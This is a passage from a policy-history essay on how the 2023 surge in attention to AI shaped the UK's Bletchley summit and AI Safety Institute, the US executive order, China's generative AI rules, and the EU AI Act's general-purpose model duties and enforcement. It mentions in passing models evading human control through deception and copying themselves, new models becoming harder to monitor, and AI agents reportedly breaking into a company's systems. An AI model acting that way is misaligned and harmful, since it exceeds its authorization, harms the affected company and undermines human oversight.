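| Americans more concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 38% in December 2022 | 52% in August 2023 |

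Americans became more aware of AI and more worried about it, but hardly any named it when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. By that imperfect measure, AI's public salience stayed close to zero.

The tone on Twitter also became more critical, but Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that few early users had changed their minds. People with programming and mathematical skills had tweeted first and mostly liked ChatGPT, while people whose work depends on writing joined later and were more sceptical. Most of the change came from new people joining the conversation, so a politician who followed the average tone would have overestimated how much people were turning against AI.

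Rauchfleisch and colleagues treat ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event, though it meets only some of Birkland's conditions for one. The public and policymakers learned of it at the same time, but nobody had suffered a sudden harm. Experts had to persuade governments that the product was a sign of worse to come.

### What changed among local officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) shows how politicians' opinions changed during a year of attention to AI. The researchers asked the same questions of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023.

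The share agreeing that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. After adjusting for party, age, education and other characteristics, Hatz and colleagues estimated a rise of 0.37 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.003). The Republican shift looks much larger than the Democratic one, but the difference between them was not statistically significant.

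Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in officials' expectations of how AI would affect jobs, surveillance, democracy or anything else they asked about for the years 2025 to 2050. The officials wanted more regulation in 2023, but their support did not change significantly for any particular policy, such as stronger antitrust law or a tax on robots. In Kingdon's terms, attention had put AI on the agenda but left the choice of proposals open.

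The findings of no change are weaker than the finding on regulation. Each official saw only five of the 15 policies, so about 170 people per wave answered each policy question, and the survey could easily have missed a moderate shift. On a broader question, the share who thought AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be good fell from 37% in 2022 to 22% in 2023, while the share who thought it would be bad rose from 35% to 55%. Hatz and colleagues had built an experiment around that question and left it out of their main regressions, so it is hard to say how firm the shift is.

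The two survey waves had different respondents, and Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other influences during the year. Most of the officials also thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. Ministers and members of Congress had more reason to form detailed views, and the British prime minister's views changed within about two months.

### Britain: from a white paper to Downing Street

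On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories warned of losing control of civilisation. A week later the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, such as the data protection and medicines authorities, and proposed no new law. Officials had prepared it well before the letter, and it argued mainly that light regulation would help innovation.

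On 13 April Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, published an essay in the *Financial Times* arguing that a few firms were racing towards "God-like AI" and that governments should slow them down. On 24 April ministers announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce. They presented it mainly as a way to develop British capability and use safe AI in public services, and did not mention extinction. TIME later reported that Matt Clifford, a technology investor who knew the heads of the leading laboratories, helped design the taskforce that spring.

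On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) contains their joint list of the risks they discussed, from disinformation to "existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* reported that this was the first time Sunak had publicly acknowledged such a threat. Two days later he met the head of Google's parent company, and the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) describes a conversation about growth and Britain's ambition to be a technology superpower.

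The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction on 30 May, six days after the Downing Street meeting. Yet TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak surprised the three executives there by asking why they had signed a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He may have seen the statement before its release, since the organisers were already collecting signatures, or the two people may have merged separate conversations when they recalled them more than a year later. In either case, Sunak was discussing existential risk before the statement made headlines, so the headlines cannot have started his interest.

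They probably did affect how he justified the next step. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety, and the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* refers to the previous week's warning that AI could endanger humanity. It also covers the size of the British AI industry, new scholarships, a new European headquarters for the software company Palantir, and the freedom to act quickly that ministers said Britain had gained by leaving the EU. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at the time as "in a state of panic", but the announcement reads more as if the government saw both a danger and an opportunity in AI.

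### Britain: from the taskforce to the summit

Later in June Sunak made Hogarth, who had written the "God-like AI" essay, chair of the taskforce, which was the government's main AI project. Tony Blair and William Hague, former leaders of the two main parties, had just urged in the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* that the taskforce report directly to the prime minister. By September the taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its main work was testing models for dangerous abilities.

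Sunak told a London technology conference in June that the three laboratories had promised his government "early or priority access" to their models. Nobody had agreed what this meant. TIME reports that officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and the companies' most valuable property, and the companies refused. Officials found they could run their tests through a chat interface, dropped the request, and privately admitted it had been a mistake. They settled for a promise that the companies would not log the government's tests. Because access was voluntary, officials cared more about staying on good terms with the companies than about pressing for more access.

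The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration. According to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), the declaration began with existing uses and harms of AI before turning to the most advanced models. The governments warned that these models could lead to serious, even catastrophic harm, through either deliberate misuse or accidental loss of control. They did not mention extinction or AGI. No earlier international declaration had recognised loss of control as a serious risk, but the governments used more cautious language than Sunak and the executives had in May.

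The declaration created no duties. Six days later Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told MPs that it was a communiqué and "not a treaty" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Nine developers had also agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. This agreement was also non-binding, and Clifford said that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". China joined the declaration and a planned scientific report on AI risks, but the hosts had never meant to include China in the testing agreement, because Chinese and Western developers served separate markets.

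On the second day of the summit, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models and advise the government on their risks. Officials promised to keep funding it at about the same level until the end of the decade. The institute had no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release.

When MPs asked why the government had called the summit, Clifford mostly cited rising investment in AI and uncertainty about what new models could do. OpenAI was rumoured to have spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, he said, and in 2024 developers would release models with 10 to 100 times that investment and abilities that nobody could predict. He warned that people who wished to do harm might get hold of very capable systems, and that systems might act against their users' intentions. He mentioned public interest in AI only to say that it had grown along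 with investment.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that voters pressed Sunak to act. Sunak, his adviser Henry de Zoete, Clifford and Hogarth did most of the work, and they had close contact with the laboratories. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* credits de Zoete with leading the work on the summit and the institute. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* judged the event a success but doubted that voters would notice. The public contributed indirectly, because ChatGPT's popularity made warnings about stronger systems easier to believe.

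### A changed approach without a changed law

The social scientist Sarah Cheung (2025) finds in *Generative AI, generating crisis* that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis, in which people presented the technology as a threat to humanity. She emphasises ideas, and the power to decide which ideas about digital technology governments discuss. Baumgartner and Jones would expect something similar when the accepted image of a technology changes.

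The dates support part of this. In March ministers described AI mainly as an opportunity that existing regulators could handle. By November they had a summit, an institute and a public theory of catastrophic risk. But officials added these to the March policy without replacing it. Emran Mian, a senior official, told the same MPs that the government was keeping the white paper's approach for harms from the use of AI and investing in testing for the most advanced models. The shift Cheung described was more in spending, diplomacy and language than in law. Other motives could also have produced it, including Britain's search for a role after Brexit and Sunak's enthusiasm for technology.

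The committee had recommended a narrow AI bill, but the government left one out of the King's Speech, its legislative programme, on 7 November. Mian said ministers had seen no evidence that regulators lacked powers. His answer covered sectors such as medicine and finance, but no regulator was responsible for what a developer did before release, the stage that most worried the summit's organisers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says that understanding the risks comes first and will inform rules later. In October, Sunak had similarly asked how anyone could write laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He also told the public not to lose sleep over extreme risks, which he thought unlikely.

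Some critics think that alarm about extinction prevented regulation. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that concern about existential risk in 2023 often drew attention away from passing new rules and enforcing existing ones. This is unlikely to explain why Britain first decided against a new law, because ministers made that choice in March, before they took up extinction. But the alarm may have helped them keep to it. The summit allowed the government to look active on AI without passing anything, and a minister with nothing to announce might have faced more questions about the lack of a bill.

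### The United States

American officials also started with voluntary measures. On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models before release, protect model weights and develop ways to identify AI-generated content. The dangers they agreed to test for included models helping people make biological weapons and models copying themselves, which is one way people could lose control of them.

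Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. Most of its instructions were to federal agencies, on matters such as fraud, discrimination, workers and immigration. It also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to require companies to tell the government about the training, security and safety tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. No model publicly known at the time had been trained with that much computation.

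Biden's executive order on AI defined a class of models that could pose a serious risk to security, including models able to evade human control through deception. It was the first binding American rule to name a form of losing control of AI, and it followed months of White House attention to advanced AI. This supports the view that rules aimed at the stakes of AGI depend on attention to those stakes, at least among elites. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had also found plenty to worry about in a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. The anecdote is weak evidence of what caused the order, which agencies had prepared for months, but it is consistent with a policy driven by a few people at the top.

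Companies had to report their test results, but the order did not let the government block a model. Any later president could also revoke it, and President Trump did so on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Congress gave AI as much attention as the White House did but passed no statute. On 16 May Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. The hearing showed that senators could hear about the stakes of AGI directly from a developer and still discuss something else. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence might be the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman had perhaps meant the effect on jobs.

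Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums with executives, academics and campaigners between September and December, one of them partly about "doomsday scenarios". According to Hatz and colleagues, some bills, mostly on the government's own use of AI, passed committees, but lack of consensus in Congress was the main obstacle to a broad law. On other subjects, Jones and colleagues had found the same gap between hearings and laws.

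### China

China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023. Three months later, on 10 July, it and six other agencies issued the final, binding Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August. Providers of chatbots and similar services to the public must keep banned content out of their products, respect privacy and intellectual property, and take steps against discrimination. Services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

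The agency could act quickly because it could build on its existing algorithm registry and synthetic media rules, and it did not need a vote in a legislature. ChatGPT was not officially available in China, but Baidu and other Chinese companies were launching rivals, so the agency had domestic products to regulate.

China's rule on generative AI became weaker between the draft and the final text. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, and gave providers three months to retrain a model that produced banned content. The agencies dropped both requirements and exempted research and internal use. On 28 April the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, had called for China to develop general AI while guarding against risks. The agencies may have relaxed the rule because leaders now saw AI as a race they might lose, although companies and scholars had also criticised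 the draft as unworkable. More attention from leaders probably made the rule milder.

Both texts aimed to protect social stability and the party's control of information and to prevent ordinary consumer harms, not to stop AI escaping human control. Clifford told MPs that Chinese rules were much stricter than anything in the West, partly because a state without free speech has to restrict models more tightly. He said he was no expert, but the rule's contents support his view.

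### Where attention produced binding rules

| Result | Date in 2023 | Who had to agree | Loss of control named | Legal duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company commitments | 21 July | White House and seven companies | Yes | None |
| China's generative AI measures | In force 15 August | Seven agencies | No | Yes |
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October | The president | Yes | Reporting only |
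| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | None |
| UK AI Safety Institute | 2 November | British ministers | Yes | None |

The surge in attention quickly led to steps that leaders could take on their own authority, such as calling a summit, funding a testing body or signing an order. The first international initiatives on generative AI were also steps of this kind, and none was binding. Ulnicane, in *Governance fix?*, lists them as the British summit, the G7's Hiroshima process and reports from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

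Binding rules mostly appeared where officials were already drafting them or could act without a legislature. China met both conditions. The US president could use a law from 1950, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls in October under the same powers it had used a year earlier. Italy's data protection authority used the EU's existing privacy law to stop ChatGPT from processing Italians' data at the end of March, four months after its release. It lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI made changes. EU negotiators already had a proposal to which they could add rules for general-purpose AI models.

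American states are a partial exception. According to Hatz and colleagues, state legislatures enacted 14 AI laws in 2023. None was about AGI, and some only set up study groups, but others created duties, for example on deepfakes in political advertising and on automated profiling. Several of these had models to copy, since Texas and California had passed laws on election deepfakes in 2019, and the profiling rules were part of general privacy laws that states had been passing since before ChatGPT. The exceptions therefore fit the idea that prepared drafts matter.

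Britain is a harder case because Sunak's party had a comfortable majority in the House of Commons, so he could probably have passed a narrow bill, and MPs on the relevant committee had asked for one. But he had no draft ready, thought it was too early to write one, and wanted AI companies to invest in Britain. The money and time he spent suggest that he took catastrophic risk seriously. If he did, his decision not to legislate is evidence against the strong elite version of the claim. Its defenders could answer that he thought the worst outcomes too unlikely to justify upsetting the companies.

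Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, lists other conditions that help a crisis produce effective governance, including concentrated and legitimate authority, existing channels for coordination, and aligned incentives among the main actors. China had the authority and the channels. Britain had the authority, but its incentives discouraged legislation. Congress lacked concentrated authority, and its members disagreed about what to fix.

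A year is also a short time to judge legislatures. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act nearly two years after Lehman Brothers failed. The lack of British or US federal AI legislation by November 2023 would mean little if laws had followed soon afterwards. They did not, and attention in both governments moved towards growth and competition. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes Britain's policy on AI safety as having taken a sharp turn.

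## How general-purpose AI entered the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The EU's AI Act is an unusually good case for studying how the 2023 surge in attention affected a law, because drafts exist from before and after ChatGPT's release. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the final Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The law that entered into force in August 2024 has a chapter on them.

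The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which consists of ministers from the member states, both had to agree on the text. The Council of the EU is unrelated to the Council of Europe. Its presidency, which passes to a different country every six months, chairs it and writes the compromise drafts. Once the Parliament and the Council each had a position, they negotiated a final version with the Commission in private meetings called trilogues.

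### Drafts from before ChatGPT

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its intended purpose, an idea from product safety law. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, point out that OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in June 2020, had no intended purpose. They think the Commission missed such models because it kept to the approach of its February 2020 policy paper.

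Slovenia, which held the EU Council presidency in late 2021, proposed to exclude general-purpose AI explicitly. Under its Article 52a, a company that put a general-purpose system on the market would have no obligations under the Act unless someone used the system for a high-risk purpose. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the accompanying explanation that putting such a system on the market "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements or obligations of this Regulation".

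The French presidency reversed this on 13 May 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Its draft deleted Article 52a and added Articles 4a to 4c. General-purpose systems "should be subject to proportionate and tailored requirements and obligations", according to the text in Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The Czech presidency kept the change, and its September draft had a separate title for general-purpose AI (Council of the EU, 2022).

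The French draft justified the new articles as "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". Under the Commission's proposal, a small firm that adapted a large company's model for hiring would have taken on all the legal duties, although it could not see how the large company had trained the model. Mozilla's brief *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), written days before ChatGPT's release, called the subject "increasingly contentious" and said the debate centred on models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Catastrophe was not the main issue, but some of the people proposing definitions came from the Future of Life Institute, which published its letter calling for a pause in AI development four months after the brief. In Kingdon's terms, they were policy entrepreneurs with a proposal ready before the public took an interest.

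The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared. Member states' ambassadors had approved the text on 18 November, so ChatGPT cannot have influenced it. The position was also weak, because the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) would apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and written a further act specifying how they would apply. Mozilla had warned that this could let companies weaken the duties out of public view, which is what Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict. Mozilla also thought that providers could escape responsibility by ruling out high-risk uses in their instructions.

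ChatGPT came too late to put general-purpose AI on the agenda, though it probably changed how strict the rules became. Boine and Rolnick write that European policymakers decided to add provisions on general-purpose AI after ChatGPT exposed the gap, but the drafts of the Act contradict this.

### Parliament's duties for foundation models, June 2023

Some members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had also worked on general-purpose AI in 2022, but it was not yet a priority for most of them. The Japan Times (2023) reported that generative AI did not feature prominently in lawmakers' plans as late as February 2023, but that by mid-April they were racing to update the rules. On 17 April, twelve MEPs working on the Act published a letter responding to the call for a pause, and explained their change of position more clearly than most politicians did at the time. They said they shared some of the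 call's concerns, though not its more alarmist statements, and promised rules for foundation models, which are large models that other companies can build on.

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (GALA, 2023). The position defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale" and adaptable to many tasks (quoted in Inside Privacy, 2023). Under a new Article 28b, the developers of these models would themselves have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, register their models, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

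The Council's and Parliament's positions differed in scope as well as strictness. The Council's text covered systems that might end up in a high-risk use and left the details to the Commission. Parliament's text covered the model itself, before anyone built a product with it, and wrote the duties into the law. This difference matters for the stakes of AGI because people who fear losing control of AI think a model could be dangerous whatever its buyers plan to use it for. Parliament's list of duties was mostly about other harms. Parliament did ask for "corrigibility", a term from AI safety research for people's ability to correct a system, but listed it with ordinary qualities such as performance and cybersecurity.

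### Resistance and agreement, November and December 2023

Four trilogues between June and October 2023 settled the easier questions but left the rules for foundation models unresolved. In a joint paper quoted by Verdict, France, Germany and Italy proposed in November to replace binding duties on these models with "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reports that there would be no penalties at first.

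All three governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, with its warning of catastrophic harm, less than three weeks before Euractiv's report. This seems to count against the strong elite version of the claim, that leaders who take the stakes seriously produce binding rules. However, signing the declaration may be weak evidence that these leaders took the stakes seriously.

Spain, which by then held the Council presidency, had to find a text that both these governments and Parliament could accept. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), dated 28 November, contains one attempt, which the presidency described as imposing "only very limited obligations". A later draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), was stricter in several respects and was under negotiation when the last trilogue opened on 6 December.

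| Provision | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation at which the strictest duties begin | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Separate test of market reach | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | None |
| Adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave | Not required | Required for the most capable models |
| Risks that developers must assess | From release and use | From development, release and use |
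| Energy use | Possibly in a later code | Developers must report it |

The November draft required developers to evaluate every general-purpose model, while the December draft required this only for the most capable ones.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) says that the threshold of 10²⁵ was higher than Parliament had first wanted and lower than the 10²⁶ in the Council's mandate. France, Germany and Italy got codes of practice as a way to comply, and a year in which the Commission could not fine GPAI developers, but the duties remained. Their negotiating partners could refuse the whole law, including the policing provisions ministers cared about, so bargaining may explain the result as well as attention does.

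### What developers must do

The final Act requires every provider of a GPAI model in the EU, wherever the company is based, to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Developers who release a model and its weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk, open or not, must also evaluate and adversarially test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack.

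The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate the total as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Each token costs roughly two operations per parameter to process and four more to adjust the parameters afterwards.

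Take two hypothetical models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. The smaller has 70 billion parameters and the larger 400 billion.

- Smaller model: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴, below the threshold.
- Larger model: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵, above it.

The developer of the larger model must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that the model is an exception, but it must meet the extra duties unless the Commission agrees. The developer of the smaller model has only the general duties, although the Commission can still designate the model on other grounds, such as its number of business users. Operations used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model also count towards the total, so another 4 × 10²⁴ of them would bring the smaller model to 1.03 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. Neither model would have reached the Council's preferred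 threshold of 10²⁶.

Computation is only a proxy for danger. Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a model below the threshold in 2026 may be more capable than one above it in 2023. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold.

The duties also start only when a company places a model on the market, according to a recital of the Act reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for its own research before release. The December draft's duty to assess risks from development remained, but it binds a company only if the company later releases the model.

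### Which AGI risks the law and its code name

The Act does not mention AGI or human extinction. It defines systemic risk broadly, as large-scale harm from the most capable models to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. A recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duties, lists examples including help with biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models copying themselves or training other models, discrimination, disinformation, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

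Those words about control come from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had signed five weeks earlier. Much of the rest of the list follows a code of conduct for developers that the G7 countries published on 30 October 2023. The December draft attributed the list to "international approaches". This is the most direct evidence that world leaders' attention to loss of control changed a binding AI law, since drafters in 2021 or 2022 would have had no such wording to copy.

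The wording gained practical force through the code of practice that independent experts wrote for the Commission and published in July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other way. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

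The record fits the claim that AI laws depend on attention to the stakes of AGI, at least among elites. Rules for general-purpose AI had been drafted by May 2022, when few leaders discussed loss of control, and it was not among the reasons given for them. It was added after leaders had talked about it. But the duty to assess systemic risk could well have passed without the recital on loss of control. MEPs also wanted to protect copyright and limit disinformation, and several governments wanted large American companies to bear more of the burden. Attention to AGI stakes probably does more to explain why the code covers loss of control than why the code exists.

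### Why Parliament's narratives barely changed

Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the narratives about AI in the European Parliament's documents stayed largely the same from 2020 to 2024, even after ChatGPT. Throughout the period, Parliament presented AI as something that people can govern effectively, called for coordinated regulation, and portrayed the actors involved mostly as heroes or beneficiaries. This suggests that the surge in attention did little to change how MEPs understood AI. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the study. Its publisher, CAIS, is a German internet research institute with no connection to the Center for AI Safety.

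For the conference paper *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, Goldmann hand-coded about 1,400 narratives in 18 documents from the European Parliament and 25 from the German Bundestag, treating each narrative as a story with a setting, characters and a plot. Her preliminary result was that both parliaments mostly told "stories of control", in which policy can manage a problem. The next most common were stories of improvement in the European Parliament and stories of decline in the Bundestag.

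The rules could change while the narrative stayed stable because "this technology is risky, and our law can manage it" applies to both hiring software and GPT-4. An MEP who believed this in 2021 could support regulating more kinds of AI in 2023 for the same reason. The narrative may even have made the extension easier, since an MEP who thought AI could not be controlled would have had less reason to amend a law about controlling it.

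Most of the changes to the rules also happened outside the documents a study of Parliament would cover. Council officials brought general-purpose AI into the drafts in 2022. Negotiators set the final threshold in a trilogue and took the wording on loss of control from international declarations. A few paragraphs on foundation models would hardly shift the average tone of reports that also discuss health care, policing and competition with China.

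This counts somewhat against Baumgartner and Jones's theory, in which a changed image of a subject opens the way to large policy changes. They could answer that the big change was the Commission's decision in 2021 to regulate AI at all, and that the GPAI chapter extended it. Goldmann and Plümer's finding fits that reading, but it would fit Kingdon's theory just as well, since a bill was already moving through Parliament and people attached their proposals to it.

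### What the Omnibus delayed and what it left alone

By 2025 European leaders were talking more about competing with the United States and China than about catastrophic risk. In February the Commission announced it would withdraw a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. The GPAI duties were already law and began to apply on 2 August 2025 as planned, although some companies had asked for a delay. Companies with models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

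In November 2025 the Commission proposed an "Omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act. It took effect in late July 2026.

| Rule | Original date | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |
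| Commission's power to enforce the GPAI duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

A scandal probably contributed a good deal to the new ban. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after users of its Grok chatbot had made sexualised images, some possibly of children, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). By April the presidency had listed the new prohibitions in the Council of the EU's negotiating mandate (2026) among the topics on which it wanted member states to be flexible. Negotiators were able to add a prohibition within months of a visible harm because a bill for reducing regulation was already under negotiation.

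The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, which the Commission had designed in 2021, when few voters cared about AI, and spared the GPAI rules, which negotiators had added during the surge. This does not show that attention makes rules last longer, because there were other reasons to expect the same result even if attention made no difference. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of European businesses, and the technical standards those businesses needed were not ready. The GPAI rules apply to far fewer companies, many of them American, which had already been working under them for a year. Governments could also have postponed the high-risk rules quietly, whereas suspending duties already in force would have looked like a repeal.

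### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents from GPAI providers, evaluate their models, order corrections and issue fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The date had been in the law since 2024, so it was not a response to the news that AI agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems in July.

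The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, had 36 people in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). That is a small staff for checking the world's most capable models, but far more than existed when the Act passed.

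The first formal requests for information went out that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. More than 30 companies had to explain why they had not published a detailed summary of their training content. A second group of requests covered the safety, security and outside evaluation of developers' models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, had found the AI Office very cooperative until then, and took the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready.

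In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents and reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market, so the Commission had probably not yet taken those steps.

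Fining an American company would have political consequences. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened to retaliate. The letter's signatories also worried that the strictest duties depend largely on what developers declare about themselves, so they asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the figures for training computation.

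## Industry opposition and its arguments, 2023 to 2026

The 2023 surge in attention to AI also reached the companies that AI rules would bind. OpenSecrets, which tracks lobbying in Washington, counted 158 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2022 and more than 450 in 2023. Some were unions and universities that wanted more rules or research money, so the rise doesn't measure opposition. But if alarm about AI leads opponents to organise faster than supporters, raising the alarm could make binding rules less likely.

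Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, argue that ChatGPT's release was a focusing event that strengthened the largest technology companies. They add a technology stream to Kingdon's streams of problems, proposals and politics, and think these companies dominate it. This gives the companies influence over the other streams, and Khanal and colleagues think the companies use that influence mainly to serve themselves rather than to promote innovation.

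Some of what happened in 2023 fits this account. Executives described the problem to Rishi Sunak and to senators, offered voluntary testing as an answer, and decided how much access government testers would get. The account explains less well why AI companies soon took opposite sides on the same bills. Culpepper had found that business can lose its advantage when companies split in this way.

### A race between regulators and the industry

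The Stanford economist Steven Callander gives a reason to expect organised opposition even without alarm. His 2025 chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Regulating AI*, describes regulation of a new industry as a race.

1. Policymakers cannot know the best rules in advance, because they learn about most harms only once people are using the technology.
2. Wider use makes the industry larger, and a larger industry can do more to help or hurt politicians at elections.
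3. By the time policymakers know which rules they want, the industry may be strong enough to stop them.

Callander makes this argument in words, but invented numbers make it clearer. Suppose an industry starts at size 1 and doubles every year. It can block regulation once it reaches size 8, and policymakers know enough to regulate well once it reaches 16. The industry reaches 8 after three years and 16 after four, so it can block regulation before policymakers know enough. If it doubled every two years, it would reach those sizes after six and eight years and could still block regulation first. Policymakers could regulate in time if they learned enough before the industry reached size 8, or if they raised the size at which it can block them to, say, 32.

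Callander therefore looks for ways to stop market power from becoming political power. A legislature could give a specific agency authority over AI before companies can choose the regulator that suits them. It could also keep the companies with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and the most popular message. Neither is certain to work. The survival of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Callander's example of an agency that should have existed earlier, was in doubt by 2025.

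In this model, an industry's political power depends on the number of voters in the industry and its suppliers, where those voters live, how sympathetic the public is, and how much money the industry has. AI developers had money in 2023 but employed few people in few places. Data centres let them claim to create jobs in many more states. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026) reports that Build American AI, a pro-industry group, spent over $5 million on advertisements in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas in the autumn of 2026. In one advertisement, the group credited data centres with more than 95,000 jobs in Ohio.

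Callander, following the economist Mancur Olson, advises anyone predicting a political outcome to look less at polls than at the power of the interest groups on each side. In his account, voters matter only if an issue would change their vote, which is close to the opposition's version of the claim.

### California's SB 1047

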